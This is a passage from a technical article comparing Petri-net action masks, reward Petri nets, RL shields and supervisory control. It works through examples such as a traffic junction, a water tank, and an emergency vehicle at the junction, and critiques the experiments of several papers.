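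The experiment therefore does not compare masking with a penalty. Sachweh and colleagues give no violation rates for agents that received the bonus, and they may not have trained any. Five weights with four possible values each would make 1,024 combinations, not 256. For the masked agents, the bonus was switched off, which leaves four weights and 256 combinations. For the unmasked agents, either one weight must also have stayed fixed or the researchers left out some combinations, but they don't explain which. If the fixed weight was the bonus, no unmasked agent was rewarded for obeying the rules.

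Selecting the best runs is another weakness. The best of 256 runs is partly due to luck, and the researchers seem to have trained only one agent for each combination. The 200 test simulations show how good these particular agents are, but not how much the result would vary with retraining. The two best masked agents differ by 0.34 in average waiting time, which is half the gap between the best masked agent and the best unmasked one. Several training runs with the same weights would have made the result more convincing.

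The article also gives inconsistent figures for the unmasked agent's violations, with an average of 45% in the text but 35.5% and 39.1% in the table. The 45% may be an average over all of training, because the text also mentions that the share fell over time, to about 37% for one agent.

Masked exploration probably accounts for part of the improvement. Every agent acted at random for the first 200,000 steps. If random choices were uniform, the chance of ending a green phase at each step was 1/9 for an unmasked agent and 1/2 for a masked one, so their green phases lasted nine and two steps on average. Allowing for the time with all lights red, the masked agent would have gone through about 62,000 green phases and the unmasked agent about 18,000. The masked agents did learn faster at first, but the experiment changed exploration, choice and update all at once, so it cannot show how much each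 contributed.

The results are good evidence that a deep Q-network can learn a useful policy under a Petri net's restrictions, but much weaker evidence that the mask improves traffic flow.

### Reward Petri nets and reward machines

A Petri net can also guide an agent without forbidding anything. In *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees*, Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer (2026) use tokens to track an agent's progress through a long task and reward the agent along the way.

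In a reward Petri net, each transition has a reward and a guard, which is a condition that must be true before the transition can fire. Suppose an agent has to find a key, pick it up, carry it to a door and unlock the door. Each time the agent completes one of these steps, a token moves forward and the agent receives part of the total reward. Without the net, the agent would receive nothing until it unlocked the door, which it might never do by chance.

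A disabled transition in the junction's net forbids the corresponding action, but in a reward net it only means that the agent earns nothing for that step yet. The agent can still walk to the door without the key, or into a wall. It should observe the marking, though, because the same action can earn a reward in one marking but not in another.

A reward net may not reliably record violations. If the agent permanently fails a step, the net deducts a small amount (1% of the reward for success in the experiments) and lets the agent try again. In an example from Schmeil and colleagues, the agent once violates a condition that must always hold, but the net resets that step and a token still reaches the place that stands for success. They prove that success in the net matches success in the task only if no step can fail permanently. Allowing retries is sensible for teaching an agent, but it would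 be unacceptable in a net that controls traffic lights.

Schmeil and colleagues start from a temporal behavior tree, which describes a task as steps to complete in order, in parallel or as alternatives, and translate it automatically into a Petri net. The shape of the tree also affects how the reward is divided among the steps.

They tested the method in five grid worlds of increasing difficulty, from unlocking a door to searching a maze with locked doors, hidden keys and obstacles. All the agents used PPO, a common policy-gradient method. There were four versions, with five training runs each:

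- an agent with only the environment's usual reward for finishing
- an agent that also observed the state of the tree, but was rewarded only at the end
- an agent whose reward was spread evenly over the tree
- an agent whose reward increased from step to step

The versions with a tree generally learned faster than the ordinary agent, and they learned some tasks that it failed to learn. According to Schmeil and colleagues, nobody had previously found PPO settings that worked for this type of maze. Observing the tree helped even without intermediate rewards, though the results varied a lot between runs. Rewards that increased worked slightly better in the mazes. With them, the agent needed about 500 episodes to learn the simplest task and between 3,000 and 13,000 for the others.

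The trees have a considerable advantage in this comparison because someone has already written down the steps of each task, while the ordinary agent has to discover them. The experiments therefore show that this knowledge helps, but not that a Petri net is the best way to supply it.

A reward machine is the finite-state counterpart of a reward net. It is a finite state machine whose current state determines the reward and changes with events such as "the agent is at the door". Like a reward net, it forbids nothing. If the steps of a task have a fixed order, the two are about the same size. If the steps can be done in any order, each additional step doubles the number of states in the reward machine, as each additional machine did in the workshop, but adds only a few places to the net.

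Schmeil and colleagues mention this advantage for parallel tasks, but they did not test their nets against reward machines. Their parallel tasks were also small. In one, the agent could fetch the key and clear the obstacle in either order, which a reward machine could easily track. They plan to extend the monitoring of behavior trees so that it can also act as a shield during learning.

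## Shields and how they differ from a net

A mask taken from a net depends only on the current marking, so it does not account for what may happen after an action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. To build a shield, designers work out in advance the situations from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. The shield then keeps the agent in those situations.

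### From a safety property to a game

Computing a shield starts from a safety property and an abstraction of the environment. A program translates the property into a safety automaton, a finite state machine that reads every step of a run and leaves its set of safe states as soon as the run breaks the property. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot may not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton counts the robot's consecutive steps there.

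The abstraction is also an automaton. The designer chooses a set L of labels, which are coarse observations such as "the car is close to the left wall". The automaton must accept every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce, and may accept others. It contains no rewards or probabilities, and it can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

A program then combines the two automata into a game between the agent and the environment. Each game state g pairs one state from each automaton. In every round, the environment picks a label l, the agent picks an action a, and both automata move, which gives the next game state δ(g,l,a). The agent loses if the safety automaton reaches an unsafe state while the environment has kept to the abstraction.

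The winning region W contains the game states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. The program finds it by removing states:

1. Start with W₀, the set of all game states in which the agent has not lost.
2. Keep a state only if the agent has an answer to every label: Wᵢ₊₁ = {g in Wᵢ : for every l in L there is an action a with δ(g,l,a) in Wᵢ}.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out. The remaining set is W.

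The procedure removes states by working backwards from the violation. The first round removes the states from which the environment can force a loss in one step, the second removes those from which it can do so in two, and so on. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the same procedure as adding states to a dangerous set rather than removing them. The procedure takes time proportional to the size of the game's graph, so it is fast unless the graph is enormous.

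In the game state g, after the label l, the shield allows the actions

λ(g,l) = {a : δ(g,l,a) is in W}.

The finished shield is a finite state machine, whether it masks actions or replaces them. A program computed which actions it allows in each state, whereas someone had to draw the state machines described earlier.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In linear temporal logic, with X for "in the next second", the timing rule for opening is

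G((closed and X open) → (XX open and XXX open)).

Suppose the valve has just opened. The agent cannot close it for three seconds, and in the worst case nothing flows out and the water rises by 2 litres a second. If we count in whole litres and treat 99 as the highest safe level, the computation gives these limits:

| Time the valve must still stay open | Highest level in the winning region |
|---|---|
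| none, the agent may close it | 99 litres |
| 1 second | 97 litres |
| 2 seconds | 95 litres |

The first round removes the levels 98 and 99 with one second to go, because another 2 litres would take the water above 99. The second round removes 96 and 97 with two seconds to go, because they can lead to the levels just removed. One second after the agent opens a closed valve, there are two seconds to go and the water may have risen by up to 2 litres. The agent may therefore open the valve only at 93 litres or less.

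The lower limit works the same way. A closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank can lose 3 litres, so the agent may close it only if the tank holds at least 4 litres.

The full game has 602 states. This number fits six valve conditions (open or closed, for one second, two seconds, or three or more) times 100 water levels, plus one state for losing and one for when the environment has departed from the abstraction.

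Suppose a designer draws a net for the tank, with a place Level and a complementary place Room that together always hold 99 tokens. The transition "open" requires two tokens in Room, enough for the next second's water. At 95 litres Room holds four, so the net allows the agent to open the valve. In the worst case the level then goes to 97, 99 and 101. The tank overflows before the agent may close the valve, even though every check of the present marking was correct.

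The designer can fix the net with a single arc weight. If "open" takes six tokens from Room and puts them back, it is enabled only at 93 litres or less, as with the shield. But the designer has to calculate the six beforehand by multiplying three seconds by 2 litres per second. If the manufacturer later asks for four seconds between changes, the weight must be eight, and nothing in the net shows this. With a shield, the designer changes the timing rule and runs the program again. A program can also compute such look-ahead on a net, which is the job of a supervisor.

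### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct, meaning that no run of the shielded agent breaks the safety property and the agent always has at least one action left. The game starts in W. From any state in W, whatever label comes next, at least one action keeps the game in W, and the shield allows only such actions. By induction, the game never leaves W, and W contains no state in which the agent has lost.

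A shield that forced the water-tank agent to follow one fixed safe routine would also be correct, but the agent could learn nothing. The second result, minimal interference, rules this out because the shield disables an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far.

To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct such an environment, which at each step chooses uniformly at random among the developments that the abstraction allows. If the shield blocks an action, the environment player can force a violation after that action. A violation of a safety property happens after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of allowed developments has a positive probability in the constructed environment. So if the agent takes the blocked action, a violation has a positive probability whatever the agent does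 afterwards.

Both results depend on the abstraction. The shield is correct only if the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, an agent that opens it at 93 litres can end up with 102. Minimal interference is also relative to the abstraction, so the shield can forbid actions that are safe in reality. If the water pressure never allows more than 1 litre a second, opening the valve at 94 litres is safe, but the shield still forbids it. A coarser abstraction is easier to get right but leaves the agent less freedom.

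If the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the agent counts as having won, and the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state". This makes mathematical sense, because a shield is not expected to handle an environment it was not built for. But the agent can no longer lose, so the shield allows every action from then on. In the worn valve example, a rise of 3 litres in one second would make the shield stop protecting the tank just when protection is needed. A designer should connect the paradise state to an alarm and a safe shutdown, much as Gu and Zhu's program stops when it detects an event that matches no enabled transition.

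### The first experiments

The 2017 experiments were small, and the shields took no more than two seconds to compute. In the grid worlds, only the unshielded agents received negative rewards for breaking a rule. In another test, a simulated car drove around a block on a map of 480 by 480 pixels. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank test, agents with and without a shield found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

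In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steers a submarine and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. It also may not surface while it has enough oxygen but no rescued divers. The shield prevented all violations of these rules and left the score about the same. However, the agent received only the screen image, while the shield read the oxygen, the depth and the number of divers directly from the simulator. Outside a simulation, reliable sensors would have to provide that information.

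These results showed that shields can work with several kinds of learning algorithm, including deep Q-networks. They give little evidence about larger problems, and in the grid worlds the abstraction was an exact copy of the environment.

### Shields that accept a small risk

The game treats a one-in-a-million accident in the same way as a likely one. In a windy street, this can mean that a delivery drone may not fly at all. Many newer shields therefore use a Markov decision process and limit the probability of a violation. If xₕ(s) is the smallest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps, then x is 1 for unsafe states, x₀ is 0 for all others, and

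xₕ(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′).

The shield blocks an action if the expected value of x after it is above a threshold ε.

Koenighofer and colleagues tried this, looking 20 steps ahead, with a simulated drone that had a 5% chance of being blown off course in each cell. With ε = 0, the agent learned to fly all the way around a building, which was safe but slow. Agents with thresholds of 3% and 5% flew between the buildings, staying slightly farther from them than an unshielded agent did. They also learned faster and earned more reward than either the unshielded agent or the agent with ε = 0.

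A shield can let small risks add up. Suppose the probability of an accident must not exceed 10%, and a shortcut carries a 6% risk. The shield allows the shortcut each time, because the agent could still be careful afterwards. An agent that takes it four times has about a 22% chance of an accident. Koenighofer and colleagues give a similar example and accept the problem, because shields that track past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

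Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, take a stricter view. They point out that the usual probabilistic shields guarantee no particular level of safety, and they prove that no shield of this general type can be both safe and as permissive as possible. Their proof needs only a small example, which amounts to the following:

- A coin toss sends the agent into the left or the right room. In each room, one action is harmless and the other certainly causes an accident. The limit on accidents is 50%.
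- A policy that is reckless in the left room and careful in the right one has an accident half the time, so it is safe by this standard. The same goes for a policy that is reckless only on the right.
- A policy that is reckless in both rooms always has an accident.

Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the reckless action. The shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. If it allows the action in both rooms, it also allows the third policy. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy.

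Heck and colleagues therefore settle for shields to which no further policy can be added without losing safety. In the example, such a shield might allow recklessness on the left and forbid it on the right. They build these shields step by step from logs of past behavior, and every intermediate version is safe. However, a permissive shield can require very large logs.

Another solution is to make the agent declare its intentions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds safety information to the state and restricts the agent's choices in this larger process, which keeps the best safe policy available. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a violation budget, which is the probability of a violation it is still allowed. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next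 state, and the expected budget after the step may not exceed the current one. Before the coin toss, an agent with a budget of 0.5 could assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield allows exactly the safe policies. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the shield now receives the information it lacked in the left room.

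A plain Petri net has no probabilities, so it cannot express a probabilistic limit. It can count how often an agent takes a shortcut and block the second attempt, but someone has to calculate beforehand that only one attempt is acceptable.

### Online shields, changing rules and numbers

A shield computed in advance covers every combination of state and action, most of which the agent will never encounter. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features in the model. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) proposed computing the shield while the agent runs. For example, a service robot in a long corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, so a program can use that time to work out the risk of each possible turn over the next k steps, allowing for all the ways other robots might move.

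The longer version, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), describes the method's limits. The method has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the robot must be able to wait if the answer is late. It does not detect dangers more than k steps away, and the robot may enter a situation in which every action is risky. If an agent has to decide at every step, as at the traffic junction, the method is unlikely to work.

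Könighofer and colleagues tested shielding on a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. The shielded agents did better during training in all cases. But when the shield was removed, most of their policies were less safe than those of agents trained without one, even when the shielded agents had received negative rewards for blocked actions. The shield therefore has to stay on after training, as does the action mask from a Petri net.

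Rules may also change while an agent is working. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, consider a robot that discovers obstacles only when they come within range of its sensors. With n possible obstacles, there are 2ⁿ sets of rules, too many to compute a shield for each. Instead, a program computes one shield per obstacle in advance. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that the shields for those obstacles all allow.

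In some states, one shield may require the robot to go left while another requires it to go right, which leaves no allowed action. The program removes each such state, along with any action that could lead to it, and repeats this until every remaining state has an allowed action. Nets that share a resource can deadlock in the same way.

Computing the separate shields took a few minutes, and adapting them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. Computing a new shield from scratch each time was up to five times slower. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond sensor range as unsafe until the robot has seen it. This is very cautious, but it guarantees that the robot always has a safe action, even when an unexpected obstacle comes into range.

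Another extension concerns numbers. Standard shields use properties that are true or false, such as "the valve is open". Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, allow comparisons between numbers, even if the numbers have no upper limit. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the agent answers with y. There are two rules:

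- If x is less than 10, the next y must be greater than 9.
- If x is at least 10, the present y may not exceed x.

Suppose x was 5 in the last step and is 10 now, and the agent proposes y = 11. The first rule requires y to be at least 10 and the second requires it to be at most 10, so the shield changes y to 10.

To compute such a shield, a program replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula describing which combinations can occur. For example, no number x is both less than 10 and at least 10. The program can then solve an ordinary game and translate the result back into numbers. If several corrections are safe, it can pick the one closest to the agent's proposal. Rodríguez and colleagues note that a faster, simplified translation stays correct but makes the shield interfere more often than necessary.

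All these shields enforce safety properties. They can help with goals that have no deadline, but only indirectly. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that should eventually reach its destination. A shield can prevent the drone from draining its battery on the way, which would make arrival impossible, but it cannot easily determine when a circling drone has wasted too much time. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a winning region for a wider class of requirements, and its shield allows exactly the steps that keep the goal attainable.

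### Does a shield need complete knowledge?

Sachweh and colleagues argue for using a net instead of a shield. They object that a shield requires "complete knowledge of the environment" and its critical states in advance, and that someone must then implement this knowledge by hand in a separate mechanism.

A shield can be built from an incomplete model of the environment. The shield for the water tank uses upper and lower limits on the flow, but no information about how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn. The shield for the car uses only the distance to the walls. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. A program computes the shield from the two automata, which also limits the work done by hand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026)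 presents software that derives a shield from a model and a safety property and passes it to the agent as a mask.

A weaker version of the objection is correct. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, though they consider it unavoidable.

Recent methods replace part of this prior knowledge with data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each unknown probability from recorded transitions and compute a shield for the worst case within those ranges. The shield is safe if the ranges contain the true values, which they do with high confidence. Their experiments show that a shield based on single best estimates can violate the safety limit. With more data, the ranges shrink and the shield restricts the agent less. The designer still has to supply the list of states, the safety property and the recordings, which can come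 from sources such as a simulator or earlier operation. Collecting them by letting an untrained agent act freely on the real system would risk the violations the shield is meant to prevent.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) extends a shield with one set of data and certifies it with another, but it assumes an initial safe set. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a neural network has learned to estimate risk, and the theory covers only environments without randomness. This guarantee is weaker than a proof about a known model, especially early in training.

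All of this also applies to a Petri net. The junction's net is safe only because somebody knew which lanes cross and arranged the arcs around Safe to match. The net also needs verification, hand-written mappings and a separate wrapper to enforce it.

Comparing the net with a shield for the same junction shows what kind of knowledge each needs. The safety property would be that two groups are never green together. The abstraction would contain only the fact that lights change when the agent commands it, and nothing about cars. Suppose that a redundant command, such as turning a red light red, has no effect. The two methods then allow different numbers of the agent's nine actions:

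| Situation | Allowed by the net | Allowed by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| All lights red | 5 | 9 |
| One group green | 2 | 6 |

When one group is green, the shield blocks only the three commands that would turn another group green. The net also blocks four harmless commands, because its transitions describe the proper procedure for changing the lights. Of the 32 combinations of marking and action that the net blocks, only 12 are dangerous.

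The shield's freedom is of little use here, and an agent may learn faster with the shorter list. In an office, however, the goal may be to follow the procedure itself. A rule that an invoice needs two signatures is easy to draw as a net. It can also be a safety property, but somebody would have to write it down separately, and a property that only forbids fraudulent payments would be useless without a model of fraud.

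The better argument for a net is that a firm may already have a reliable process model, but probably doesn't have the abstraction of its environment that a shield needs. But if the danger comes from water, wind or other vehicles, the process model contains too little information, and the net's designer has to work out the same facts that a shield's abstraction would contain.

Scale is a more serious problem for shields than missing knowledge. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but expect that real applications may need far more. A net avoids this problem while it runs, though proving properties of it may still take a lot of computation.

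### Net, state machine and shield compared

The table assumes a net without a supervisor and a state machine that somebody has drawn by hand.

| | Petri net | Finite state machine | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer supplies | places, transitions, arcs and an initial marking, with links to real conditions and actions | states, arrows and an initial state, with the same links | a safety property, an abstraction of the environment and a way to read its labels |
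| What a program computes | the enabled transitions at each step, and any proofs beforehand | the arrows leaving the current state, and any proofs beforehand | the winning region, usually beforehand, and then the safe actions at each step |
| Look-ahead | only what the designer has built into the arcs | only what the designer has built into the arrows | as far as the abstraction allows, or a fixed number of steps for online and many probabilistic shields |
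| Size | often grows in proportion to the number of independent parts | one state for each combination that can occur | up to the number of states in the safety automaton times the number in the abstraction |
| Form of guarantee | whatever someone has proved about the net, as long as the net matches the environment | whatever someone has proved about the machine, under the same condition | correctness and minimal interference by construction, as long as the abstraction covers the environment; for some probabilistic shields, a limit on the risk |

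## Adding a supervisor that allows for events the agent does not control

The designer of the water-tank net had to work out by hand that the valve may open only if the tank has room for six more litres. With a supervisor, a program can do this kind of look-ahead on the net itself. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the underlying theory, the supervisory control of discrete-event systems, in the 1980s. These systems change only when an event happens, such as a command, an arrival or a breakdown, and a Petri net is one way to describe them.

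The designer first divides the net's transitions into controllable ones, which the wrapper can refuse, and uncontrollable ones, such as a machine failure or an approaching ambulance. The agent's actions are all controllable. The designer also lists the forbidden markings, such as those in which two crossing groups of traffic both have a green light.

Gu and Zhu define a supervisor as a function that assigns to each marking M a set S(M) of transitions that may fire there, always including the uncontrollable ones. A transition can fire only if it is enabled and belongs to S(M), so the mask allows fewer transitions.

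The supervisor does not decide which of the permitted events happens. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) cites critics who consider this unrealistic because most real machines wait for commands instead of producing events themselves. The objection is weaker for a learning agent, which proposes actions itself.

### Computing the most permissive safe supervisor

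A marking can be dangerous without being forbidden, because uncontrollable transitions alone may lead from it to a forbidden one. The computation starts from the forbidden markings and works backwards:

1. Let W₀ be the set of all reachable markings that are not forbidden.
2. Keep a marking only if no uncontrollable transition leads out of the set: Wⱼ₊₁ = {M in Wⱼ : M + C(·,t) is in Wⱼ for every uncontrollable t enabled at M}.
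3. Repeat step 2 until no more markings drop out. The remaining set is K*.

If K* does not contain M₀, no safe supervisor exists, because the environment could cause a violation even if the agent did nothing. Otherwise, the supervisor permits an enabled controllable transition t at M exactly when M + C(·,t) is in K*.

This supervisor is safe because every firing it permits stays in K*. It is also the most permissive safe supervisor. For any other safe supervisor, let Y be the set of markings that the net can reach under it. Y contains no forbidden marking, and no uncontrollable transition leads out of Y, since that supervisor cannot block such a transition. Step 2 therefore never removes a marking in Y, so Y lies in K* and this supervisor permits every firing that the other one permits.

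If a safe supervisor of this kind exists, there is always a single most permissive one, unlike with the probabilistic shields of Heck and colleagues. This is because if uncontrollable transitions cannot lead out of either of two safe sets of markings, they cannot lead out of their union.

However, the supervisor needs to know the marking. In the more general setting of *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025), the supervisor cannot observe some events, so it must make the same decision after any two runs with the same observed events. Combining two solutions may then not produce another solution. Researchers therefore often impose a stricter condition, called normality, for which a largest solution again exists.

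### Keeping a run able to finish

Refusing every action is safe whenever a safe supervisor exists, but then the agent gets nothing done. The designer can therefore list the markings in which a run counts as finished and require the supervisor to be nonblocking, meaning that from every marking the supervisor lets the net reach, some permitted sequence of firings leads to a listed marking.

Gu and Zhu start from K* and alternate between two removals. One removes every marking from which no sequence inside the current set leads to a finished marking, and the other is step 2 above. They have to alternate because each removal can leave markings that the other must then remove. When neither removes anything more, the remaining set is the largest that is both safe and able to finish, which Gu and Zhu call K↑. The most permissive nonblocking supervisor permits exactly the controllable firings that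 stay in K↑.

In the earlier example of two robots that share a drill and a clamp, we count a run as finished when both tools are free. The computation removes the deadlock from the net's six reachable markings. The supervisor therefore stops B from taking the clamp while A holds only the drill, and stops A from taking the drill while B holds only the clamp, but each robot can still do its job.

Now suppose a human worker replaces A, so the wrapper cannot refuse A's steps. Once the deadlock has been removed from the set, step 2 also removes the marking in which B holds only the clamp, because the worker may pick up the drill at any moment. The supervisor then has to refuse B the clamp from the start, so B can never work.

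Gu and Zhu show that the computation takes time proportional to at most the square of the number of reachable markings, multiplied by the number of transitions. It runs before the agent starts, and afterwards the wrapper only looks up each marking in a table. But the table has an entry for every marking, so this form of supervisor loses one of the main advantages of a Petri net.

### The game behind the supervisor

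K* is the winning region of a game. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) describes rounds in which the supervisor picks a set of permitted transitions and the system fires one of them. When a net constrains an agent, "the system" means the agent and its environment together. The supervisor loses when the net reaches a forbidden marking.

The game used to compute a shield removes every state in which the agent has no safe action. A supervisor, however, may refuse every action and wait, so K* can contain markings in which the agent has no permitted action. If the agent has to act at every step, the designer must rule out these markings separately.

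*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) sets out the formal connection between supervisors, which come from control engineering, and the game-based methods of computer science. Ehlers and colleagues note that the two research communities had mostly worked on these problems separately.

The requirement that a run can finish does not fit an ordinary game, because the objective of such a game concerns single runs. An endless run does not violate the requirement if the system could have turned towards a finished marking at every point. Detecting a violation therefore also requires considering the runs that did not happen. In the temporal logic used earlier, the requirement is AG EF *finished*, a formula about branching possibilities. To handle it, the 2020 article uses a different type of game, which it calls an obliging game.

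Learning can also help construct the supervisor. *Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (2021) uses learned value estimates to build a supervisor that stays within the winning region and keeps as many of that region's states reachable as possible.

### Turning a limit into a place

Many safety rules are linear limits on the marking, of the form

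L·M ≤ b,

where L is a row of whole-number weights, one for each place. A single extra place, the monitor place, can enforce such a limit without a list of markings. Its tokens represent the part of the limit that is still unused:

M(monitor) = b − L·M.

At the start it must therefore hold b − L·M₀ tokens. When a transition t fires, the marking changes by C(·,t), so L·M changes by L·C(·,t), and the monitor place has to change by the opposite amount. Its row in the incidence matrix is therefore

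−L·C.

A negative entry in this row becomes an arc from the monitor place to the transition, and a positive entry becomes an arc in the other direction. The monitor place holds b − L·M tokens, and this number cannot be negative, so the limit L·M ≤ b is always met. The construction works only if the initial marking satisfies the limit.

For the junction, the rule "at most one group green" is

Green₁ + Green₂ + Green₃ + Green₄ ≤ 1.

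L has a 1 for each Green place and a 0 for each Red place, and b is 1. Every RtoG transition raises the sum by 1, so its entry in −L·C is −1 and it takes one token from the monitor place. Every GtoR transition lowers the sum by 1, so it puts one token back. All the lights start red, so the monitor place starts with 1 − 0 = 1 token. The monitor place has the same arcs and initial token as the place Safe in the net of Sachweh and colleagues.

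The same method works for the workshop with ten machines. If the fuse can carry three machines at once, the limit On₁ + … + On₁₀ ≤ 3 gives one place with three tokens. Each machine takes a token when it switches on and returns it when it switches off. A table for the same supervisor would need 176 entries, one for every permitted combination. Machines that draw twice as much current as others get a weight of 2.

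A monitor place never blocks more than it has to. It blocks t at M only if it holds fewer than L·C(·,t) tokens, which means that L·M + L·C(·,t) would be greater than b. Bagheri, Aghaazizi and Doustmohammadi (2024), in *A Novel Supervisory Control Algorithm to Avoid Deadlock in a Manufacturing System*, write that such a supervisor is maximally permissive when all transitions are controllable, and that this condition is rarely met in practice. Gu and Zhu point out that it is enough for the transitions that raise the sum L·M to be controllable. At the junction, car arrivals can be uncontrollable because they don't change the number of green lights.

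The place for unused approvals is also a monitor place, but it limits how often transitions fire.

A monitor place enforces only its own limit, however, and does not ensure that the run can finish. The robots' drill and clamp are each modeled as a place with one token, which prevents two robots from using the same tool at once, but together these two places cause the deadlock.

### An emergency vehicle at the junction

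Suppose the city installs a receiver that turns the west–east light green whenever an emergency vehicle approaches from the west or the east. Unlike the priority system described earlier, which also turned the other light red, the receiver changes only the west–east light. In the net, the change to green is an uncontrollable event that moves the token from Red *we* to Green *we*.

To let the computation do all the work, start from the net without the place Safe. It has 16 reachable markings, and 11 of them are forbidden because at least two groups are green. The first round checks the other five:

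| Marking in W₀ | After the emergency event | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| all red | only *we* green | yes |
| only *we* green | the event changes nothing | yes |
| only *sn* green | *sn* and *we* green | no |
| only *wnes* green | *wnes* and *we* green | no |
| only *swne* green | *swne* and *we* green | no |

The second round removes nothing, because the event leads from "all red" to "only *we* green" and both markings are still in the set. K* therefore has two markings. The supervisor lets the agent change the west–east light freely but never lets any of the other three groups turn green. Since this is the most permissive safe supervisor, every other safe supervisor also keeps these groups red permanently.

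The result is correct, but no city would accept it. An emergency vehicle may come through only once a week, but the computation, like that of an ordinary shield, does not depend on how rare an event is. A probabilistic shield with a small risk tolerance might allow the other green lights, but a collision could then happen on the day the vehicle comes.

### Tightening a limit

The recipe for monitor places gives a misleading result here. The emergency event raises the number of green lights by one, so its entry in −L·C is −1, and the recipe adds an arc from Safe to the event. That arc disables the event in the net while the north–south light is green, so the proof that two groups are never green together still holds. At the real junction, the receiver turns a second light green anyway. Gu and Zhu's program would detect this mismatch and stop, but only after cars had started crossing in both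 directions.

Wang, You and colleagues (2015), in *Transformation From Legal-marking Set to Admissible-marking Set of Petri Nets*, distinguish between legal markings, which respect the limit, and admissible ones, from which uncontrollable transitions alone can never lead to a violation. A monitor place for the original limit keeps the net among the legal markings only if it can block every transition that would lead out. Otherwise the designer has to replace the limit with a tighter one, L′·M ≤ b′, that meets two conditions:

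- Every marking that respects the new limit also respects the old one.
- L′·C(·,t) ≤ 0 for every uncontrollable transition t, so that the monitor place never has to block it.

At the junction, the designer can add Red *we* to the sum:

Green₁ + Green₂ + Green₃ + Green₄ + Red *we* ≤ 1.

The emergency event takes a token from Red *we* and puts one in Green *we*, so the sum stays the same and the new monitor place has no arc to the event. This place starts with 1 − 1 = 0 tokens. Turning any of the other three groups green takes a token from it, and only turning one of those groups red again would add one. The place therefore stays empty forever, and the three groups stay red. The tightened limit leads to the same two markings as K*, so in this case it restricts the agent no more than the event makes necessary.

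Allowing for uncontrollable events often takes more than this. Suppose an agent may put up to two barrels of chemicals in a vat, and chemicals A and B react by themselves as soon as both are in it. The reaction is uncontrollable, uses one barrel of each and produces toxic fumes. The fumes are forbidden, so the vat may hold A or B but not both. This leaves five admissible fillings: empty, one or two barrels of A, and one or two barrels of B.

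No set of linear limits on the vat's contents permits exactly these five. If a limit with weights v and w permits two barrels of A, then 2v ≤ b, and if it permits two barrels of B, then 2w ≤ b. Adding the two inequalities and halving the result gives v + w ≤ b, so the limit also permits one barrel of each. The designer has to give something up. One good choice is

A + 2B + 3·Fumes ≤ 2.

The reaction changes this sum by −1 − 2 + 3 = 0, so the monitor place has no arc to the reaction. The limit permits four of the five fillings and excludes only the one with two barrels of B.

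A program that tests "no A or no B" would permit all five. Wang and colleagues likewise transform one limit into a logical expression of several, not all of which have to hold at once. Their method does not need a list of reachable markings. They also give a counterexample to an earlier algorithm that was supposed to do the same, so the output of such methods is worth checking with a model checker.

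According to Wang and colleagues, a method by Moody and Antsaklis finds a tighter limit with little computation and gives a simple supervisor, but usually not the most permissive one. Later refinements recovered some, but not all, of the lost behavior. Methods that start from the reachability graph can identify every admissible marking but become impractical for large nets, such as the one for ten junctions.

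A designer can also start with the method that takes less computation. If the tightened limit still leaves the agent enough freedom, the designer does not need to compute the exact set.

### Turning the event into a request

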